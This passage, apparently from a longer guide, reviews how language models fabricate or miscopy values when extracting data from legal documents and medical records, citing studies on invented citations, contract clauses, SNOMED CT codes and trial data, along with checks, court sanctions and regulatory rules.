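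For the most important fields, a sensible compromise is to show the reviewer the document and the field's definition first, and reveal the model's value only after the reviewer has written one. For other fields, the screen can show the passage above the value, with the definition beside it. The user can also add a few wrong values to the review queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove these planted errors before anyone uses the records.

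### When to measure again

A newer model can be worse at recognising blank fields. In Roig's study, the lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens was 1.19% for GLM 4.5, 7.04% for GLM 4.6 and 16.27% for GLM 4.7. Reasoning settings also matter. Lewis found that GPT-5.4's overall accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose from 88.7% with reasoning off to 97.9% at medium reasoning.

The same model can have different fabrication rates on different systems. On one hardware platform, DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 14.38% at three temperatures, while on another its rates ranged from 6.35% to 8.43%. Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the model caused the difference. Users of a hosted model can't see such a change, so it makes sense to repeat a small test regularly, perhaps once a week, even when the provider hasn't announced any changes.

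Users need to run a full test after any change to the model, its reasoning setting, the prompt, the schema or the OCR software, and when a new type of document arrives. If the provider offers a fixed model version, users should request it by name and record it with every output.

Comparing only the error rates before and after a change is a weak test, because a rise from three errors in 300 values to six could easily be chance. Running the old and new versions on the same labelled documents and reading every value that differs is more informative. Running the old version twice first shows how many differences to expect without any change.

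The labelled documents also become less useful over time, because the user adjusts the prompt to fit them and new models may have seen the public ones in training. Keeping some documents out of all prompt development helps with the first problem, and changing the names and dates in the test documents helps with the second. Roig's earlier paper, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), did this on a larger scale by generating four sets of documents with the same structure but different details. The best models' accuracy varied by less than 2% between the sets, so a much larger drop on a user's altered documents would suggest that the model relied partly on memory for the originals.

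## Legal documents

Lawyers and legal researchers extract values from contracts, court decisions and discovery files, which opposing parties exchange before trial. They may want a contract's parties, start and end dates, notice period and liability cap, or a court decision's date, outcome, factual findings and holding (the legal point the court decided).

An error in an extracted date can cause someone to miss an appeal deadline. Suppose a party has 15 days (an invented time limit) to appeal against the tribunal decision of 3 February 2012. The last day is 18 February. If the record gives the decision date as 13 February, the last day appears to be 28 February, and a lawyer who files on the 20th is two days late.

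A misattributed finding can affect a person's later cases. Suppose a decision reads, "The Minister submits that the claimant used a false passport. The panel does not accept this." A model might list the false passport among the panel's findings and quote "the claimant used a false passport" as evidence. A search of the decision would find those words, even though the panel rejected the claim.

### Invented cases and misreported documents

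Most legal hallucinations that make the news are nonexistent cases that a chatbot produced when a lawyer asked for precedents. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York cited at least six such cases from ChatGPT, and the judge fined them $5,000. ChatGPT had no source document and generated the cases from patterns learned in training, so exposing such cases takes a search of a legal database. An extraction error, by contrast, misreports a document that the user supplied, and checking the output against that document can expose it.

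Newer models do not always invent fewer legal citations when they write from memory. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the early models' citations were to cases that didn't exist or had a different name. The share fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from 2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates don't measure how well the same models copy a date from a contract.

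*AI Hallucination Cases*, a list by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the list contained 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters (42%), a filing cited a real authority that did not support the claim it was cited for.

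Not all of those 933 matters are extraction errors, because a model can misdescribe a famous case from memory, and the list doesn't record whether anyone gave it the text. The categories also overlap. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. There is no total for misquotations, but Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) ranks fabricated citations as the most common type among 719 incidents and includes misrepresented precedents and false quotations among the other frequent types.

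The closest match to an extraction error may be *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, a Maryland federal case from January 2026. Charlotin lists four misrepresented "exhibits or submissions" in it, along with one fabricated case and one fabricated exhibit. Even in this case, the model may not have been given the exhibits, so these may not be extraction errors.

The legal-data company Vaquill analysed the list on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 US entries, 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 so far. Penalties vary widely. Of the 587 lawyer entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Many other entries record only a warning. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, reports monetary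 sanctions in 97 of 524 instances from 2025 and referrals to disciplinary authorities in 59.

Courts have reacted badly to superficial corrections. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the source of the $110,204 figure, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them, and the court called this a cover-up. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who attached invented quotations to real cases, then corrected this by removing the quotation marks but keeping the inaccurate account of what the cases held. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He made these errors even though he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

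### Professional duties and the record that would meet them

In the United States, lawyers' duty to check their filings comes from general rules that predate language models. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have evidentiary support. A date miscopied from an exhibit falls under the factual requirement, even if every case cited in the filing is real.

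The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is non-binding, applies the duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision to generative AI. As Vaquill summarises it, lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on permitted use, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Buying a specialist product doesn't remove the duty to check. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), where a lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the federal appeals court warned that tools from trusted legal publishers still carry the risk.

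Supervision also covers work received late from someone else. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules. One had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors, and the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

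Newer rules deal specifically with citations. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Demir describes a similar proposal from the State Bar of California and one in Texas, under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered but declined to adopt a certification rule for AI.

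None of these rules prescribes a format for recording where extracted values came from. For the tribunal's decision date, a record like this should let another lawyer repeat the check:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Field definition | Date after the word "Decision" |
| Value | 2012-02-03 |
| Source file | File name, page, and a checksum (a code that changes if the file does) |
| Passage | "Decision 3 February 2012", copied from the file by code |
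| Status of the statement | The tribunal's own statement |
| Extraction | Model version, prompt version and date |
| Checks | Passage located; digits match; support scorer accepted |
| Reviewer | Name, date and any change made |

The reviewer's entry matters most under Rule 11, because software cannot make the inquiry the rule requires of the lawyer. The record also helps if an error reaches a court. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit told lawyers to report such errors immediately and disclose their source. It fined the lawyers in that case $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before the court for six months, and said an early admission and apology might have led to lighter sanctions.

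### Copying facts from criminal verdicts

In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) tested extraction on Slovak criminal verdicts. Each conviction contains a passage, often one very long sentence, that sets out what the offender did, when, where and with what result. It usually follows a phrase such as "is found guilty that" and ends before the word "teda" (therefore). Official statistics record little beyond the section of the criminal code, so researchers who want to know what happened need this passage.

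The team compared two methods. One used regular expressions (text search patterns) to find the opening and closing phrases. The other gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 the judgment, a definition, examples and the usual phrases, and told it to return null with a reason if the passage was missing. Two law students marked the correct passage in each of the 400 test judgments.

| Method | Passage returned (%) | At least 95% of characters correct (%) |
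|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| Flexible patterns | 97.0 | 89.5 |
| Gemini | 98.75 | 91.75 |
| Flexible patterns, then Gemini if they failed | 99.5 | 92.0 |

Gemini's five missing passages came from verdicts that exceeded its length limit or triggered its safety filter, probably by mentioning subjects such as drugs. Users working with criminal files should expect some similar omissions and count them separately from null answers.

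Bendová and colleagues then compared 100 of Gemini's passages with the source, character by character. Average similarity was 99%, but only 26 passages were exact copies. Another 71 were 95–99% similar, and three were between 80% and 94%. The changes mainly affected special characters and uncommon legal terms. An average passage has about 1,250 characters, so a 1% difference is about a dozen characters, enough to change a date and an amount. Changed words can be just as serious. In *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits*, Molinari, Amantea and colleagues (2025) report that in their earlier work on Italian judgments, ChatGPT substituted misleading synonyms that even legal experts found hard to notice.

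The remedy was code that found the passage in the verdict that best matched Gemini's output and stored that passage instead. Every stored passage is therefore an exact excerpt. If no passage is similar enough, the case counts as a failure.

The same step would correct one error in the tribunal record. If the model quotes "Decision 13 February 2012", code can replace the quotation with the document's "Decision 3 February 2012" and compute the date from that. But replacement can't correct wrong boundaries, and Gemini sometimes stopped too early or ran past the end of the facts.

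### Invented and incomplete contract clauses

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on 510 commercial contracts in which experts had marked 41 types of clause. Each model processed every contract three times and either extracted a clause or answered that it wasn't present.

| Model | Absent clauses that the model invented (%) | Present clauses that the model missed (%) |
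|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 18.0 |

The models that invented fewer clauses missed more real ones. Judging by the published rates, a typical contract lacked about 28 of the 41 clause types, so Gemini invented about five clauses per contract and Llama about two. But Llama missed 52.8% of the clauses about amounts and other numbers.

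The paper's headline hallucination rate, about 52%, is the share of correctly found clauses whose extracted text differed from the experts' version in any amount, condition or exception, as judged by another model. Between 62% and 71% of the mismatches concerned scope, so an extract that covered a little more or less than the experts had marked may have counted as a hallucination. Nobody checked the judging model's labels against human judgement. The error rates for each type of clause are more useful than the total. They were 29–35% for clauses about dates and 65–74% for those about numbers or obligations.

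GPT-5.2 and Qwen had almost the same total but made different mistakes. GPT-5.2 added a condition in 21.0% of its wrong clauses, while Qwen left one out in 23.7% of its own. A reviewer can find an added condition by looking for it in the cited passage, but finding a missing one requires reading the whole clause and whatever it refers to.

Yadav and Gurugubelli also had a small model, Gemma 4, debate its own extractions in several roles, including a sceptic that challenged each clause and a supporter that could use only exact quotations. On 120 contracts, the debate reduced the number of invented clauses from 524 to 287, but the number of real clauses with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641.

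*A Few Good Clauses* (2026) tested six systems on 26 fields from 24 contracts, and they also had trouble with amounts. F1 scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 for the contract's name, but from 0.25 to 0.48 for its annual value. With so few contracts, the score for a field that many of them lack may depend on a handful of cases. None of these tests used discovery files, which mix emails, scans and duplicates, so their rates may not apply to such files.

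### Citations and holdings in court decisions

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to extract legal issues from Italian tax judgments, along with the laws and cases the judge relied on for each. Two tax-law experts checked the results for 50 judgments and found that 31 of the 264 extracted references were hallucinated. Twenty of these were supposed "principles of law", including 12 phrases that appeared in the judgment but weren't principles. Of the 235 ordinary references to laws, cases and official guidance, 11 (4.7%) were hallucinated.

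A filter then looked for each reference in the judgment in three ways:

1. It searched for the same text, ignoring spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
2. If that failed, it converted references to standard identifiers and compared those, so that different abbreviations of the same law would match.
3. If that failed too, it looked for the reference's number with its year within 100 characters.

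Principles had to match the text and appear on a list of 182 that the experts had approved. The filter removed 29 of the 31 hallucinated references and 7 of the 233 valid ones. The two hallucinated references it missed had the wrong court, but their numbers and years both appeared in the judgment.

Finding a reference in the judgment doesn't show why it is there. After filtering, the experts considered only about 73% of the references relevant to the issue. Most of the others were real citations from elsewhere in the judgment. The experts also rejected about one in five of the model's explanations of why the judge had cited a source.

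Support checkers have difficulty with court decisions too. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions from New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decisions contradicted but 15.4% of those that the decisions did not address. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7% of the unaddressed claims, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8%. Gemini was also used to build the test, which may have favoured it.

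One decision mentioned a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision never described it that way, but many models accepted the claim that the case involved this offense. Demir and Canbaz count accepting the claim as an error. A lawyer could reasonably treat the statute as a second source, but then the record should cite the statute too.

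Models also often pick a wrong answer when the right one isn't on the list. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir showed models a passage from a US opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and asked them to choose the missing holding from five options or answer "none". In 1,670 questions, none of the holdings was right, but six general-purpose models still picked one 38% to 86% of the time. As in Usman's tests, many models passed over the option to decline.

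The same study tested "decision models", a recent type of hosted model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious of them, picked a holding in 30% of the questions where no option was correct, and answered "none" in 26% of the questions where one was. Such a model could give a second opinion on a field with a fixed list of values, such as hearing type. However, Demir cites work in which Jev stayed confident even when it had no relevant information.

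### Legal text that defeats simple checks

A contract may require 30 days' notice, and an amendment signed two years later may change this to 60. The original clause still supports "30 days", so the quotation check and the support scorer would both accept the outdated value. If the user keeps each contract with its amendments and asks the model for every statement of the notice period, with the date each took effect, a lawyer can decide which one is in force.

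Defined terms and cross-references can spread the evidence for one value across a contract. A clause may allow termination "within 30 days of the Effective Date", while page 2 defines the Effective Date as the date of the last signature and page 40 shows the signatures. The deadline needs all three passages as evidence. If a quotation omits a phrase such as "except as provided in Section 4.2", a limited duty looks unlimited. The evidence field should accept several passages. Code can also look for capitalised terms and section numbers in a quotation and fetch the text they refer to.

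**Scans and unusual layout.** Slovak courts put spaces between the letters of important words, as in "L I K E T H I S", and file conversion adds stray spaces and line breaks. Simple patterns found the facts in 31.7% of the 112,864 verdicts that Bendová and colleagues collected. Patterns that allowed for the spacing and used phrases taken from the verdicts found them in 96.8%. On a scanned exhibit, a stamp or handwritten correction may cover or replace the printed date, so the reviewer needs to see the page image beside the OCR text.

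**Bilingual records.** If the tribunal issued its decision in French, the quotation "3 février 2012" would support the extracted date 2012-02-03. But a model working in English may return "3 February 2012" instead, and an exact search for those words in the decision would fail. The prompt should ask for the original words, with any translation in a separate field. Dates such as 03/02/2012 need particular care because some places put the day first and others the month. If two language versions disagree, the user has to find out which one prevails. Many contracts specify this.

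Court decisions can contain statements that the court did not accept, because they repeat the parties' arguments, quote lower courts and include dissents. Piccioli and colleagues note that Italian tax judgments often list cases that a party cited and the court never took up. In the New York test, models on average correctly rejected 97% of claims with an altered condition, but only 86% of claims that swapped the majority's view with a dissent. The schema can require a status for each statement, such as "found by the court", "argued by a party" or "from a dissent". The quotation should include the words that show this status, such as "The Minister submits that".

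The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as an example, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first imported the fake case's full text and linked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image.

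## Medical records and clinical studies

Hospitals use language models to fill in parts of patients' records and to turn diagnoses and operations into codes. Medical researchers use them to collect data from patient records and published trials. A wrong value in a patient's record can change their treatment. A wrong code can cost the hospital money or make an insurer pay for something that never happened. In research, a wrong number can distort the evidence doctors use to treat other patients outside the study.

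### Filling patient records

An error in extracting data from a breast cancer report can directly harm the patient. Pathologists test the tumour for three receptors, and the results help doctors choose drugs. Tumours with a lot of one receptor, HER2, often respond to drugs that target it. If a model returns "negative" for a HER2-positive tumour, the patient may miss that treatment.

*Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* (Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues, 2026) tested four small hosted models on extracting receptor results from 532 pathology reports. The prompts included conversion rules, such as counting a HER2 score of 0 or 1+ as negative, 2+ as equivocal and 3+ as positive. A reviewer who finds "2+" in the report can therefore check an extracted value of "equivocal". If the report gave no result, the correct answer was "not reported".

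However, the code also entered "not reported" when the model left out a field or part of its output was unreadable. A reader of the finished record couldn't tell whether the pathologist had left out the result or the extraction had failed. Failed requests and scans with too little text had their own labels, but the scoring treated these as "not reported" too. Any of these failures would therefore count as correct if the report contained no result. A separate status such as "extraction failed", kept in the scoring, would avoid both problems.

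In October 2024, three hospitals in Taiwan began using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft the notes that nurses pass on at the end of a shift. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. For each part of the note, software fetched the data from the hospital's systems and sent them to Gemini with instructions to use only this input and add no new values.

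During development and testing, Gemini still sometimes returned an average body temperature that was not in the record. Even a correctly calculated average can mislead. If a patient's two readings were 36.8 °C and 38.6 °C, for example, the average of 37.7 °C would hide the fever shown by the second reading.

The team tightened the prompts and required a nurse to confirm every note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. It stopped using the model to structure vital signs, and the system now shows the recorded values directly. The hospitals already had these readings in a database, so processing them with the model could introduce errors without adding information. Chen and colleagues found the model more reliable for picking out findings from radiology reports, though they did not formally measure its accuracy.

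Nurses changed 51% to 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Nobody classified the changes, so they could be corrections, additions or style edits. The average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, although the earlier figures cover only one month.

A shorter time could mean less typing or less careful checking, and the published breakdown doesn't show which. Gemini's drafting time is about 13% of the total in every hospital, shift and month, which suggests that somebody estimated the split instead of measuring how long nurses spent on review.

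A children's hospital in China had better results. In *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used extraction as one step in predicting how long operations would take. Alibaba's Qwen3, running inside the hospital, extracted four short descriptions of a child's anatomy from free text and returned the original wording for each.

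An engineer with more than ten years' experience with clinical data checked the extractions from 500 randomly chosen cases against their source text. An extraction with any false or invented content scored zero, and an incomplete one lost points for what was missing. Average scores for the four fields were 99.6%, 99.2%, 98.9% and 93.4%.

These are good results on a fairly large sample, but the task was fairly easy. The fields stayed close to the wording of the notes and required no dates or calculations. There was only one checker. The scores count omissions and inventions together, so the 93.4% doesn't mean that 6.6% of the descriptions were invented. An error would do less harm here than in a receptor result, because the values only helped to schedule operating rooms.

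### Errors in the human data

When a model and a hospital database disagree, the error can also be in the database. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, using German notes about 100 men with prostate cancer. Staff had already copied up to 61 values per patient from the notes into a research database. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, do the same. They ran it five times on each note and took the majority answer.

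In one study, researchers developed the prompts on 90 patients and tested them on another ten, for whom an expert had verified the reference values. The model matched the reference for 83.8% of the test values, gave a different value for 8.6%, and gave no value for 2.0%. For the remaining 5.5%, it gave a value where the reference had none.

Agreement in the development data varied widely between fields, from 17% for some dates to 100% for the study site, the tumour group and the tumour type. The perfect scores mean little because every patient attended the same hospital for the same kind of cancer, so each of these three fields had the same correct value throughout.

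About 7.5% of the values that staff had entered for the ten test patients also needed correction, mostly dates. Staff were still more accurate than this model, but a model that copied every value perfectly would have scored only about 92.5% against their uncorrected data.

In the development data, for example, the database had no date for 24 patients' first assessment of how well they could manage daily activities, so the comparison counted the model's answers as mismatches. When the researchers went back to the notes, they found the date for 23 of these patients. The model had given the right date for 14, so more than half of the apparent errors were correct values that the staff had missed.

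The form required a full date of diagnosis, but the notes probably gave only a month or a year, since nine of the ten reference dates in the test data fall on the first day of a month. This is the false precision described earlier, but here it is in the reference. The model matched only five of the ten dates. One of its answers gave the month as 19, an error that ordinary code could have rejected.

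The model also used 1 January 1901 as a placeholder for dates it couldn't find. A null would be safer, because a later program could treat the placeholder as a real date and calculate that a patient had lived with cancer for more than a century.

### Codes need two sources

An extracted medical code needs support from two sources. The note has to support the diagnosis or procedure, and the current official list has to contain the code with that meaning. Similarly, suppose the tribunal's database identifies panel members by number, and A. Moreau is number 4127. The decision supports the name but does not contain the number, so the record also needs the tribunal's official list of members.

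German hospitals bill for operations partly through codes from an official catalogue. In Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 coded 100 reports of operations on meningiomas, tumours in the membranes around the brain. A report counted as correct only if the codes covered the approach, the main procedure and every applicable extra, such as monitoring the nerves during surgery. The researchers varied the reference material that GPT-5 received:

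| Material supplied | Reports coded correctly (%) | Hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| Official catalogue | 44 | 51 |
| Phrases from earlier reports, with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| Detailed coding rules | 79 | 8 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

Lehmann and colleagues count both nonexistent codes and real codes attached to the wrong content as hallucinations. The 662-page catalogue halved the number of hallucinations but did not increase the share of correctly coded reports. It lists which codes exist but gives little help in deciding when an operation justifies one; the rules and example phrases provided that help.

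A nonexistent code is easy to catch by checking the catalogue, so a real code for something the surgeon did not do is more likely to end up on a bill. If the wrong code is for the main procedure, the insurer's reviewers may reject the claim. The hospital is paid less when a code for an additional procedure is missing. All the operations were of one type at one hospital, so other departments would have to write and test their own rules.

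### Invented codes in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT is an international vocabulary that gives each clinical concept a number. Pneumonia, for example, is 233604007. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could assign these numbers to terms in hospital discharge summaries. The collection contained 272 summaries, 68 of them for testing. Each model worked in four settings:

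1. **Terms supplied.** The researchers marked the terms, and the model only had to give the codes.
2. **Character positions.** The model found the terms itself and gave their positions and codes.
3. **Copied terms.** The model copied each term, stated which occurrence it meant and gave the code.
4. **Retrieval.** The model copied the terms, software found the five official names most similar to each one, and the model chose from those five.

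The table shows the range across the three models. A code counts as nonexistent if it was not in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT.

| Setting | Nonexistent, all codes (%) | Nonexistent, distinct codes (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms supplied | 13.6–19.3 | 34.5–52.5 | Not applicable |
| Character positions | 12.2–18.8 | 19.5–55.0 | 2.2–9.5 |
| Copied terms | 10.9–17.8 | 24.9–34.5 | 31.8–55.3 |
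| Retrieval | 0–0.003 | 0–0.02 | 23.3–25.5 |

Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of all codes and 19% to 55% of distinct codes did not exist. The share is higher among distinct codes because correct codes repeat often and most invented ones appear only a few times, as with the panel members' names earlier. The rate among all codes is the useful one for estimating how many entries in patients' records are wrong.

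Supplying the terms did not reduce the number of invented codes, perhaps partly because the prompt required a numeric code for every term, with no option to leave one blank. A model that copied the terms itself could leave out those it couldn't code. But providing a code for uncertain cases did not always help. In the setting with character positions, the prompt suggested 000000000 for such cases, and Sonnet still had its highest rate of invented codes there, 55% of distinct codes.

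Short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, caused many of the inventions. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests and measurements. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it once gave a LOINC code with the right meaning and another time gave the code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

### What a check digit can expose

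The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which the Verhoeff algorithm calculates from the other digits. In 233604007, the final 7 is the check digit, and the two zeros before it mark the number as a concept in the international edition. The algorithm detects any change to a single digit and any swap of two different neighbouring digits, so 233604107, with one digit changed, and 233640007, with two swapped, both fail.

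A model that invents a SNOMED CT code one token at a time usually gets the check digit wrong. The published rates imply that at least 96% of the distinct nonexistent codes broke SNOMED CT's formatting rules, nearly always because of this digit. The paper's conclusion gives the share of malformed codes as about a third, which is inconsistent with its own tables.

A random final digit is right one time in ten, so an invented code can still pass by chance. Looking codes up in the official list finds every nonexistent one. The lookup has to use the right edition and release, because between 3% and 5% of the distinct codes were real but no longer active, and some came from additions to SNOMED CT by organisations such as Britain's National Health Service and the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente.

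Neither check tests whether the code fits the patient. One of the summaries includes the words "identifying a pneumonia cannot be seen". The code 233604007 does mean pneumonia, and the word appears in the summary, but the summary does not support the diagnosis. For the support check, the software should replace the code with its official name, because a scorer can compare "Diagnosis: pneumonia" with the passage but may not be able to interpret 233604007.

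### Why retrieval fixed only part of the problem

Retrieval almost eliminated nonexistent codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each. A schema that listed only the five candidates and null would have prevented those two, if the provider enforced it with constrained decoding.

Recall was only 23% to 25%, however, compared with 32% to 55% when the models wrote codes from memory. The model cannot choose the right concept if it isn't among the five candidates, and Born and colleagues did not try longer lists. The software searched using only the copied term, without the surrounding text that could clarify an abbreviation such as "RDW". Retrieval did improve the overlap between the coded text and the reference, so the lower recall may not be a real loss for every use.

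All seven researchers are affiliated with Emtelligent, which sells a competing system. They used a commercial medical language engine to re-annotate the summaries, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove annotations it classified as wrong. They acknowledge that this favours their own product and describe its F1 score of 90% as an upper bound, not a fair comparison. The bias mainly affects recall and accuracy. It does not affect which codes count as nonexistent, because that depends on the official list, not on the annotations.

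KIRI, an open-source system that won an earlier competition on this task, is a fairer comparison. It chooses codes from a dictionary, so it cannot output a made-up code. It reached an F1 of 78%, compared with 61% for the best language model, but only KIRI had been trained on the new annotations.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The tests had the models answer without extended reasoning, which had lowered accuracy during prompt development, and without a tool for looking up codes. A current model with such a tool may do much better. The lookup and the support check would still be worth keeping, since they take little time and don't depend on which model produced the code.

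### Collecting data for research

A systematic review collects the results of all the relevant studies on a question, and often combines them in a single estimate, called a meta-analysis. For a treatment meant to prevent deaths, the calculation may start with four numbers from each trial: the deaths and the participants in each group. The risk ratio is

$$RR = \frac{a/n_1}{c/n_2}$$

where a of the $n_1$ treated patients died, and c of the $n_2$ untreated patients did.

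Suppose that 10 of 100 treated patients and 20 of 100 untreated patients died. The risk ratio is 0.5, so the treatment appears to halve the risk of death. If only 80 treated patients completed the trial, the paper may report that number too. A model that extracts 80 as $n_1$, the number of treated patients, raises the ratio to 0.625. If it swaps the two groups, the ratio becomes 2, and the treatment appears to double the risk. Searching the paper for the extracted numbers would not catch either mistake, because they all appear there.

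Models have also invented such numbers. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 117 publications, up to August 2024, on automated extraction from medical studies. Seventeen used large language models. In one, models made up participant numbers and guessed other details of trials. In another, a model fine-tuned on randomised trials was given other kinds of study and invented details that a trial would have contained. The risk was highest where papers left information out, implied it or described it in a complicated way. For example, a paper may give the number of people in each group but not the total.

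Schmidt and colleagues also report that researchers often couldn't locate the source of an extracted value in the paper. Asking for a quotation with each value directly addresses this problem, though it requires the checks described earlier.

They also found that some evaluations gave a model full marks for one correct paraphrase, even if it missed other mentions of the same information. A stricter test that counts every mention would give a system that found one of two a recall of 0.5. Of 13 publications that relied on prompts without examples, seven did not describe the prompts in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

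In Oami and colleagues' tests on sepsis trials, missing or incorrect data made up about 91% of all errors. With the standard prompt, invented values accounted for 4% to 10% of the errors in trial outcomes, depending on the model. A check for invented numbers alone would therefore have missed most of the errors. The models were not consistently more accurate on freely available papers than on paywalled ones, so they probably weren't relying much on papers in their training data, although the samples were small.

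A high overall score can hide errors in the numbers that matter most. *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (Challener and O'Horo, October 2026) criticised a trial that had reported 100% accuracy for a system built on OpenAI's o3. The system read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in seven fields, such as the theme, time and place. None of the fields covered effect size or the number of participants. In a newer test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, Vivekanantha and colleagues weighted all 48 fields equally, so a mistake in a description of the study counted as much as one in an outcome.

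*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, reports that one study reduced hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25% by combining GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus. When the two models agreed, about 6% of their answers were still wrong. Someone also has to resolve the cases where they disagree.

Under guidance for systematic reviews, a model can help extract data, but reviewers remain responsible for any wrong numbers. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently for its reviews. A 2025 joint position statement on AI from Cochrane and three other evidence organisations makes authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. It also asks for human oversight and open reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

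For each outcome, a reviewer can record the four numbers, the passage or table cell each came from, the group and time point each refers to, and whether $n$ includes everyone who entered the trial or only those who finished. Ordinary code can then calculate the ratio.

### When extraction software becomes a medical device

Whether extraction software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software for administrative work such as billing. It also excludes some software that stores or displays patient records, as long as the software isn't meant to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment.

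Software that recommends treatment to a health professional can also be exempt if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can see the reasons for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. Showing the source passage beside each value helps meet this condition, but does not satisfy the others.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Under EU guidance, it generally doesn't cover software that only stores, transmits or searches for data. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale.

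A tool that extracts participant numbers from published trials would normally fall outside both sets of rules. One that fills in a tumour's receptor status for an oncologist comes much closer to being covered. The Taiwanese system also drafted nursing recommendations, so a similar product in the United States or Europe would need a legal assessment, even if its maker described it as a documentation tool.

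### Sending patient records to a hosted model

Using a hosted model sends a copy of each document to the company that hosts it. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a hospital to sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any company that processes identifiable patient data on its behalf. An ordinary chatbot account without such an agreement is not suitable for patient notes.

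Removing identifiers can take the data outside these rules, but it may also remove the values to be extracted. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including every date directly related to the patient that is more precise than a year, so a model can't extract a full admission date from the resulting note. The hospital can keep the dates if it has a suitable agreement with the provider, or ordinary code can replace each date with a label such as "DATE_1" and restore the dates afterwards.

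The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats health data as a special category with extra restrictions. A hospital needs a legal basis for using the data and a contract with the provider, and must follow further rules if the data leave the European Economic Area. Replacing names with codes does not make the data anonymous for a hospital that keeps the key.

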